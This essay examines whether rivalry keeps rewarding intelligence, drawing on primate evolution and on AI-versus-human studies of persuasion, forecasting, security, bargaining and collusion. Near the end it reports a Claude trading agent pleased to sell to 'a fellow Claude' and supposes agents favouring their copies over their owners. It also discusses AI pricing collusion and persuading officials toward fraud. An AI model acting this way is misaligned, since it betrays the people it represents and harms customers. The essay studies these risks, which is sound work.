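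It is also hard to tell how much of humanity's success comes from better individual brains. Only humans have landed on the Moon, but they also far outnumber chimpanzees and can build on what others have written down. If most of the difference came from learning to share knowledge, which can happen only once, a further improvement in thinking might bring much less. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, but he thinks humans probably haven't passed every such threshold. AI systems, for instance, might share complete skills by copying them.

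### Data that could separate the causes

*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) argues that measuring parts of the brain could tell researchers more than measuring the whole, because different regions have different functions. An earlier study by the same team looked at both the whole brain and a region involved in judging the value of choices. Daily travel distance had about ten times as much weight as group size in predicting whole-brain size. But the study used only 29 brain scans from five species, so the result could change with more data.

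A more direct approach would be to measure how much intelligence helps living animals reproduce. Researchers could give wild monkeys social and foraging puzzles, then use genetic tests to count each monkey's surviving offspring. They would need to study many groups of the same species that varied in size and food supply. If cleverer monkeys had more offspring mainly where food was scarce, that would point to an ecological cause, whereas an advantage that grew with the number of capable rivals, even where food was plentiful, would point to a social one.

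Researchers would also need a good test of social skill. In 1976 Humphrey suggested one in which an animal deals with a computer-controlled "social robot" that changes its behaviour partly in response to the animal's own. He expected animals that did well on it to do well on other tests of high-level intelligence. Researchers could program the robot to compete in some trials and cooperate in others, which would show whether the same animals are good at both.

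Ancient DNA might provide evidence about our own ancestors. If a few men in each generation had fathered most of the children, as in Gavrilets and Vose's model, the genes that pass only from father to son would trace back to far fewer men than the number of women to whom the genes inherited only from mothers would trace back. Such a pattern would show that large prizes existed, though not that the cleverest men won them.

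## Machines against people in persuasion, debate and forecasting

If people owe their large brains partly to outwitting one another, they may already be close to the limit of performance in contests that depend on understanding people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to have no great advantage over trained people in forecasting political events or in persuading people to act against their own interests. If people are near the limit, well-prepared experts should do about as well as the best AI systems, and newer systems should stop improving at roughly that level. But if contests keep rewarding better thinking, AI should overtake the experts and keep widening its lead. The view that contests reward rank implies that a small lead can earn a large prize, but not who will win.

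### Changing strangers' minds

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade strangers in text chats. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, and the researchers counted only changes beyond those in the control group.

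Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, and others were the best of 1,154 competitors in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

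| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best tournament players | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. The most persuasive of the ordinary people, tournament players and debaters was a coached debater, whose estimated effect was 4 points below the AI average.

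For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

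These results count strongly against the idea that people are near the limit of persuasion in text chats. They are weaker evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's own prediction, because people give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy in a survey.

### Speed, facts and the personal touch

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Debaters in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points.

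The researchers think the fast AI won because it could fit more facts into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per chat, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims, and listeners could hardly tell when a claim was false.

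The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per chat, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and persuaded no better, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive. Slowing the AI changed the length of its messages, their timing and the number of facts simultaneously, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

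The human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts. The researchers had told the AI to concentrate on information, so its results don't show how much it could gain by tailoring its arguments to each listener.

If the machines' advantage comes mainly from speed, good tools might help people close much of the gap. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply, as a campaign worker normally could. A team with a library of well-researched paragraphs might do considerably better than one debater typing from memory.

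The AI will also gain less and less from writing more. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a rise of 4.2 points. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, each doubling adds about 2.6 points, so the next 2.6 points would take 37 more claims. The AI already writes about 1,900 words in a typical chat, which take about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading twice as much would take 16 minutes, longer than the typical chat lasted. The reader's time would then limit further gains, unless a more capable AI could choose better arguments.

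It is uncertain whether more capable models choose better arguments. AI has become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 system that could not match professional debaters and a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average. In their own experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best of the six models. But models differ in how much they write as well as in how well they reason. Researchers could test whether the gains are levelling off by giving a series of increasingly capable models the same instructions and having them all write the same number of words.

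### Donations, and what was left months later

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Donors did give up money, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from acting against one's own interests.

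Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

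In an election, a campaign's timing could therefore matter more than its persuaders' skill. A person who talks to a voter the day before the vote has an effect of about 7 points, while the effect of an AI that talked to the same voter ten months earlier has shrunk to about 2 points. The AI could talk to the voter again, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations increase the effect or whether people tire of them.

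### When the other side can answer

These persuaders competed only in that researchers compared their results. None faced an opponent who could point out false claims to the same listener, which matters if listeners can't spot them on their own.

In a debate, both sides address the same audience and can answer each other. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns and five human judges. The model won 51.2% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 8 Elo points, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average quality. This is too few debates to tell whether the model was slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents.

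Llama 3.1 is much less capable than the newest models in Hackenburg's experiments, so the result probably understates what AI can do now. The result also came from a different task, and can't show how much an opponent's replies would reduce the fast AI's lead. A better test would have an AI and a champion debater argue against each other in front of one listener, first with a limit on message length and then without one.

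### Why forecasts stop improving

Predicting a hurricane is a problem posed by nature, and predicting an election is nearly one for most forecasters, because voters don't change their plans when someone enters a forecast on a website. Forecast accuracy therefore has a limit. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose 100 independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, and nobody can learn more than that. The best possible forecast is 80% for every event, which gives an expected score of 0.16.

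| Forecast for each event | Average penalty | Chance of beating the forecaster in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1700 | |
| 75% | 0.1625 | 97% |
| 80% | 0.1600 | 74% |

Moving a forecast from 70% to 75% reduces the penalty three times as much as moving it from 75% to 80%, and more thinking can't improve it beyond that. A contest makes the last improvement look more valuable, because the forecaster who says 80% beats the one who says 75% nearly three times in four. The worse forecaster wins the rest by luck, for example when only 77 of the events happen.

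Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, argues that they can't saturate because the questions can always get harder. But harder questions keep rewarding better thinking only if there is still something to find out. Predicting next year's wheat harvest may take a lot of research, and a better forecaster can do more of it. Predicting whether a fair coin will land heads is also hard, but even the best forecaster can only say 50%.

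Even where there is a limit, people may be far from it. Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that people become experts only when they get good feedback. He cites research that found real expertise among weather forecasters and chess masters but little among intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. An analyst who waits five years to learn whether a forecast was right can't practise such forecasts very often. An AI developer can show a model only the information that was available on some past date, check its forecast against what happened, and repeat this thousands of times.

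### Bots against the best human forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had predicted things like the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

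The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. It also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which helps a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. The questions covered only about four months, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

Metaculus compares AI with experts more directly in a contest called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. As Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains, the bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period without seeing the human forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten best bots' forecasts and compared them with the professionals' combined forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

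100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the professionals gave to it. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column translates each average score into an example in which the professionals gave the right answer 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
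| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer result, published in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. People still took the first four places in the individual rankings and six of the first ten, compared with nine of the first ten in the spring. Using more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

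Two close results can't show whether the bots have reached a limit or are about to pass the professionals. If the bots' score stays near zero for several more seasons while AI models improve, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, while a clear and growing lead for the bots would count against it. In February, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027.

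The evidence from another benchmark, ForecastBench, is less direct. In July 2026 its organisers announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so the comparison with newer models depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

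Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that test worked mostly alone, though they do better in teams, and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the criticism is reasonable. The FutureEval professionals did work together, so their near-tie with the bots is stronger evidence.

As with persuasion, much of the AI's advantage in forecasting seems to come from how much it can do in a short time. A forecaster who has worked with the startup Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

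### Betting against other forecasters

Forecasting becomes a contest against opponents who adapt when forecasters bet against one another. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. As in poker, each trader knows things the others don't and has good reason not to reveal them.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and a bot correctly estimates the chance of the event at 65%. The bot can make an average profit of 5 cents per contract. But if other traders get equally good bots, they will push the price up to 65 cents, and the profit will disappear even though the forecast is as accurate as before. To make a profit, a trader therefore needs to forecast better than the rest of the market, however good the market already is.

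A forecaster who copies market prices can look very accurate in tests but can't make money by trading on those forecasts. Good Judgment points out that in an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts almost exactly matched the market prices it had been given, with a correlation of 0.994. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system relied heavily on market data and did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

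Some AI traders seem to have beaten it elsewhere. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, the company behind the fifth-placed entry in the Cup, made 6% in a few months on an initial $100,000. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, doubling his money about every two weeks on average.

That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader can earn. It also doesn't show how much came from better forecasts and how much from lucky, risky bets. Preseen's team did not finish in the top five of the Cup, so the largest profit did not go to the most accurate forecaster there. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of the company's founders expects AI to dominate these markets soon, leaving little for people without expensive tools. The bots would then have to profit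 from one another.

### From winning an argument to gaining power

A very persuasive AI may still fail to persuade people who don't want to listen. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, whereas a voter can close the chat after one message. People might also learn to distrust long, fluent replies full of statistics. There is little sign of this so far. In earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But a single experiment can't show how people will react after years of such messages. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

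The number of voters a campaign reaches can matter more than how well it persuades each one. A campaign whose canvassers move 10,000 voters by 7 points each changes opinion more than one whose chatbot moves 2,000 voters by 13. An AI that could talk to a million voters at little cost would reverse this comparison, but messaging companies could block it, and its opponents could use one too. If two equally good AI systems argue opposite sides, much of their effect may cancel out, as with the two companies that lobbied for the same licence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build the AI could then gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for.

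Changing average opinion is also very different from controlling what a particular person does. An AI that wanted a bank official to approve a fraudulent transfer would need that official to take a serious personal risk, and perhaps a second official to agree. Neither a 13-point change in opinion nor a donation of 21 pence shows that an AI could do this. But an attacker who can contact thousands of officials needs only a few of them to give in.

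Forecasting has a similar gap between winning contests and making good decisions. A government considering a new tax needs to know what would happen with and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when researchers tested AI on such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Giving an AI feedback on these forecasts is also harder, because the government will either introduce the tax or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

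## Whether rivalry among comparable AI systems keeps rewarding intelligence

Once every trader on a prediction market has a good bot, the bots can profit only from one another. As people hand more of their contests to AI, AI systems may also end up facing one another in bargaining, computer security and politics. Whether they would then keep gaining from better thinking depends on how close they stay in ability, how much room for improvement the contest leaves, and whether they keep competing.

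### How close the leading models are

Epoch AI combines the results of over 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

This count overstates how often rivals overtook each other, because it compares models rather than companies. For example, o1-mini lost first place to o1, and o3-pro lost it to GPT-5, but all four are OpenAI models. Some leads also ended by margins too small to be sure the new leader was better. The table shows the best-scoring models of several companies in Epoch's data at the time. The last column assumes that the top score rises by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

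| Company | Model | Index | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |

The first two are too close to separate, since the margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 158 to 170.

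Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. This is by a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

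The true gaps may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on raising their scores on public ones. Companies also sometimes withhold their most capable models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, objects that such comparisons also use simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

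Even so, a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose its place, like the chess player who rests for a year. It is less clear how much falling behind would hurt it. Index points don't predict win rates as Elo ratings do, so we can't tell from an 8-point lead how often one model would beat another in a negotiation or a lawsuit.

### Catching up on a fixed budget

The gaps might not stay this small if the richest companies keep increasing their spending. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary developers that both benefit from cheaper chips and better published methods. One spends the same amount on computing every year, while the other spends more each year. Using rough estimates of past trends, Fogelson and colleagues assume that chips give 1.36 times as much computing per dollar each year and that methods make each unit of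 computing 2.8 times as effective. The first developer's effective computing then grows 3.8-fold a year. If the second triples its spending every year, its effective computing grows more than 11-fold.

Whether the first developer catches up depends on what people measure. If they measure the share of questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test, both developers' scores eventually level off at the same value, because the share has an upper limit. This happens however fast the second developer's spending grows. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap disappears for every measure with an upper limit, provided that more computing never lowers the score.

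Without an upper limit, the result depends on how quickly the measure rises with computing. Suppose both developers start with C₀ units of computing, and multiply it each year by *b* and by *a*, with *b* larger. After *t* years, the logarithms of their computing are

log C₀ + t log b and log C₀ + t log a

As *t* grows, C₀ matters less and less, and the ratio of the two approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm once more turns this ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C approaches

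log(log b / log a)

For growth of five times and three times a year, this is about 0.38 (using natural logarithms). A measure that rises like log log C therefore leaves a gap that never closes. If a measure rises more slowly than this, the gap disappears, and if it rises faster, the gap widens without end. (The proof also needs a mild condition, that the measure's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

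Few measures without a limit rise as slowly as log log C, where C is the amount of computing. Squaring C, from a million units to a trillion, adds only 0.69. The richer developer will probably keep its lead on any measure that has no ceiling and that people find at all useful.

### The same lead against a fixed opponent and against a rival

In games, the two kinds of measure can describe the same players. Suppose two developers build programs for a game in which each tenfold increase in computing adds 500 Elo points, as Jones found in Hex. Both start level with a human champion who never improves. One developer's computing grows fivefold a year and the other's threefold, so the richer one gains

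500 × log₁₀(5/3) = 111

rating points on the poorer one every year.

| Years | Richer program against the champion | Poorer program against the champion | Richer program against the poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 8 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.99 |

The richer developer's advantage against the champion is about eight percentage points after one year and almost zero after four. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a better program wins no more games against people. However, the score of the richer developer's program against the poorer developer's keeps rising. The poorer developer can therefore wait for cheaper computing if it only wants to beat people, but it falls further behind the richer developer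 each year.

The numbers depend heavily on the game. At the 220 points per tenfold increase that programs gained in Connect Four, the richer program would score only about 0.75 against the poorer one after four years. The gap also closes if both programs come to play perfectly, as Jones's programs did on small boards.

Draws can also close the gap between two developers' programs. Fogelson and colleagues note that in a game without draws, a program's Bradley–Terry strength can in principle grow without limit against a fixed opponent. But if the opponent can always draw one game in five, the program's average score can't exceed 0.9, so its strength can't exceed nine times the opponent's. Both developers' programs end up close to that limit.

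A similar choice of measure arises in ordinary work. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and another on 0.1%, and a single mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the first succeeds about 90% of the time and the second 99%. But the first model's chance of success falls to one half at about 69 steps, and the second's at about 693. A customer who needs only short tasks will see little difference between the models, but one who judges them by the length of task they can complete will find the second ten times as good.

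Even where the poorer developer eventually catches up, the gap can widen first. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with tasks that take a person a fixed time, assuming that both developers start level in March 2023. Under their assumptions, the richer developer's lead in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years, and takes about ten years to fall below three points. They call these stylised estimates, not forecasts. The years before the gap closes may be the ones that matter to a company trying to win customers. If a government always buys the model with the highest score, the leader can still win the contract after the gap has almost closed, unless luck outweighs the small remaining lead.

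Fogelson and colleagues point out that the richer developer can afford ever more computing only if its income grows fast enough. If it has to spend $10 billion more to stay ahead and the lead brings in only an extra $4 billion, it will do better to let the lead shrink. Keeping a method secret would help it stay ahead, because the poorer developer would no longer benefit from that method. On measures with a limit, Fogelson and colleagues expect secrecy to delay the poorer developer in catching up, but not to prevent it as long as some progress is still shared. They similarly conclude that export controls on chips would delay a rival country on such measures but not hold it back permanently.

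### Whether security flaws run out

Computer security shows how hard it can be to tell whether a contest has a limit. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and once defenders have repaired them all, a cleverer attacker gains nothing. For some programs, engineers can prove that a particular kind of flaw is absent. But a proof covers only what someone thought to specify. Even if a proof shows that a login page accepts only the right password, an attacker can still persuade an employee to reveal one.

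Programmers also keep adding flaws as they write new code. Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 flaws and its defenders find and repair half of the remaining ones each year. If nobody adds code, about one flaw is left after ten years. If new code adds 100 flaws a year, the number left after each year's repairs settles at 100. If the defenders find and repair 90% a year, it settles at about 11.

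Better AI also helps attackers search for flaws. Suppose attackers and defenders search a program with 100 flaws, independently and equally well, and the defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone can exploit it.

| Share of the flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Equal progress on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later. Once the defenders find 99% of the flaws, an attacker who goes from finding half of them to finding all of them gains, on average, only half a usable flaw. The table overstates how much repairs protect users, since many take months to install them. But if both sides search with the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer for the attacker.

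Cheaper searches for software flaws can also make smaller targets worth attacking. A criminal won't spend $10,000 looking for a flaw in the software of a shop that has $2,000 to steal, but might spend $100. Flaws in large companies' software could become scarce while attacks on small companies increased.

AI had begun to affect the search for software flaws by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said in April could find flaws by itself. Anthropic's partners used the model to find and repair flaws before its public release. This gave defenders a head start, which matters a great deal if flaws are finite.

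The June figure alone can't show whether the flaws are running out. If better models searched the same programs every few months and found fewer flaws each time, that would suggest the flaws are running out, whereas a surge with each new model would mean that earlier models had missed many. This search also didn't involve an active defender who watches for intruders and changes the system while they are inside. To learn how much a more capable attacker gains against such a defender, researchers would have to let both sides respond to each other and improve one side's model at a time.

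Whether rivalry keeps rewarding intelligence may depend on the kind of attack. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, for example when it can reliably help someone exploit a known flaw. Cheap models will eventually pass that threshold too. Other attacks depend on being faster than the defenders or adapting to them, so the attacker's lead matters more. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that attack and defence may need different skills. One model might be better at finding flaws and another at repairing them, so a single ranking of the models would not predict who wins.

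### Bargaining between unequal agents

Bargaining experiments measure more directly what a better model gains from a weaker one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The models wrote the advertisements, haggled and closed the deals without consulting the employees. In the market whose results were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

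Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was over 12% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

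Whatever a seller gains from a higher price, the buyer loses. If a buyer and a seller both replace Haiku with Opus, and the two estimated effects add up, the price rises by 23 cents. Both would have paid for a better model and ended up with almost the same deal, like the companies that both hire better lobbyists.

People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. An extra deal can benefit both sides, because the buyer usually values the item more than the seller does. But some of these deals may have gone to Opus instead of Haiku, in which case the market as a whole gained little from them.

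The employees hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the deals as equally fair. People may therefore see no reason to pay for a better model even if they would gain money by using it, which would weaken the incentive to keep improving bargaining agents.

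This was a small and friendly market among colleagues, but earlier tests also found large differences. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of real products, such as electronics and cars. More capable models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers, though the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

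Zhu and colleagues treat the bargaining as zero-sum, which is true of the price once there is a deal, but both sides can lose if they fail to agree. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but completed so few sales that its total profit was lower than that of several other models. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale and number of sales better, and its total profit was over 13 times that of GPT-3.5, the weakest seller.

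Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured the two sides' combined gain and each side's own gain. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 supply contracts, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. Each contract set a quantity as well as a payment, so a well-chosen quantity could make both companies richer.

| | Least capable models | Most capable models |
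|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible joint profit achieved | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| Contracts on which one side lost money | 19.2% | 0.0% |

The more capable models therefore created more value, but they had less than two percentage points left to gain, as with a problem posed by nature that is almost solved. The models could still have saved time. They took about three rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers, and such delays cost 21–34% of the possible profit under the experiment's scoring.

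The division of profit between buyer and seller depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. When a model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% as a seller against the best models from the other two companies. Among one company's models, greater capability seemed to help. Against a seller using GPT-5.2, a buyer using the same model got 37.9%, and a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

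Some of these differences may be habits that the models learned in training. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that models kept making extreme opening offers whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. An opponent who noticed this could exploit it. The instructions can also matter more than the model. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the level of patience each side was told to show explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced.

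### When rivals stop competing

Rivals who could keep gaining from better play may still decide to stop. Suppose two companies use AI to set the price of the same product. If both keep it high, they share a profit of $10 million a year. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole $10 million until its rival responds, after which competition leaves both with nothing. If the response takes a year, undercutting gains $5 million once and loses $5 million in every later year. Keeping the price high is then the better choice if the chance of another year in the market is above 50%. With *n* companies, that chance has to exceed

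1 − 1/n

or 80% for five companies and 90% for ten, because each has a smaller share to protect.

Better AI could make such collusion easier. If a rival notices the lower price within a day, undercutting brings in only about $14,000 extra before the profits disappear. The companies wouldn't need to meet secretly, since each could work out that a price cut wouldn't be profitable. More intelligent players also cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that benefited everyone in the game, whereas collusion benefits companies at their customers' expense.

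Other agreements can benefit everyone, especially when the competition is wasteful. The two companies that each spend $25 million lobbying for a licence worth $100 million could agree to spend $1 million each. Each would still have a 50% chance of winning and expect to make $49 million instead of $25 million. But if one of them secretly spends $9 million, it wins 90% of the time and makes $81 million on average. The agreement will last only if each company can check what the other spends or punish cheating afterwards.

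AI developers would face the same difficulty if they agreed to limit their spending on computing, and cheap models could make it worse. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if cheap models catch up, controlling a capability may require many developers to cooperate instead of a few. Unlike a limit on lobbying, a limit on computing could also hinder useful work such as developing drugs or repairing software.

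Rivals can also come to share interests. If each lobbying company's owners also hold 10% of the other company, they gain something when it wins, so each company spends $22.2 million instead of $25 million. If they hold 25%, each company spends $16.7 million, and if they hold half, neither has any reason to spend more than the other.

Running the same AI model on both sides doesn't have this effect by itself. In Anthropic's market, Claude models haggled with each other because their instructions gave them different people to represent. One exchange hinted that this might not always hold. A seller's Claude was delighted that its ping-pong balls would go to "a fellow Claude", which had offered $3 for them as a gift to itself. Nothing suggests that the seller got a worse price, but an agent that preferred its copies to its owner could give away much more. Researchers could test for this by having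 models bargain with copies of themselves and with different models of equal ability, telling them which was which in only half of the cases, and checking whether the prices changed.
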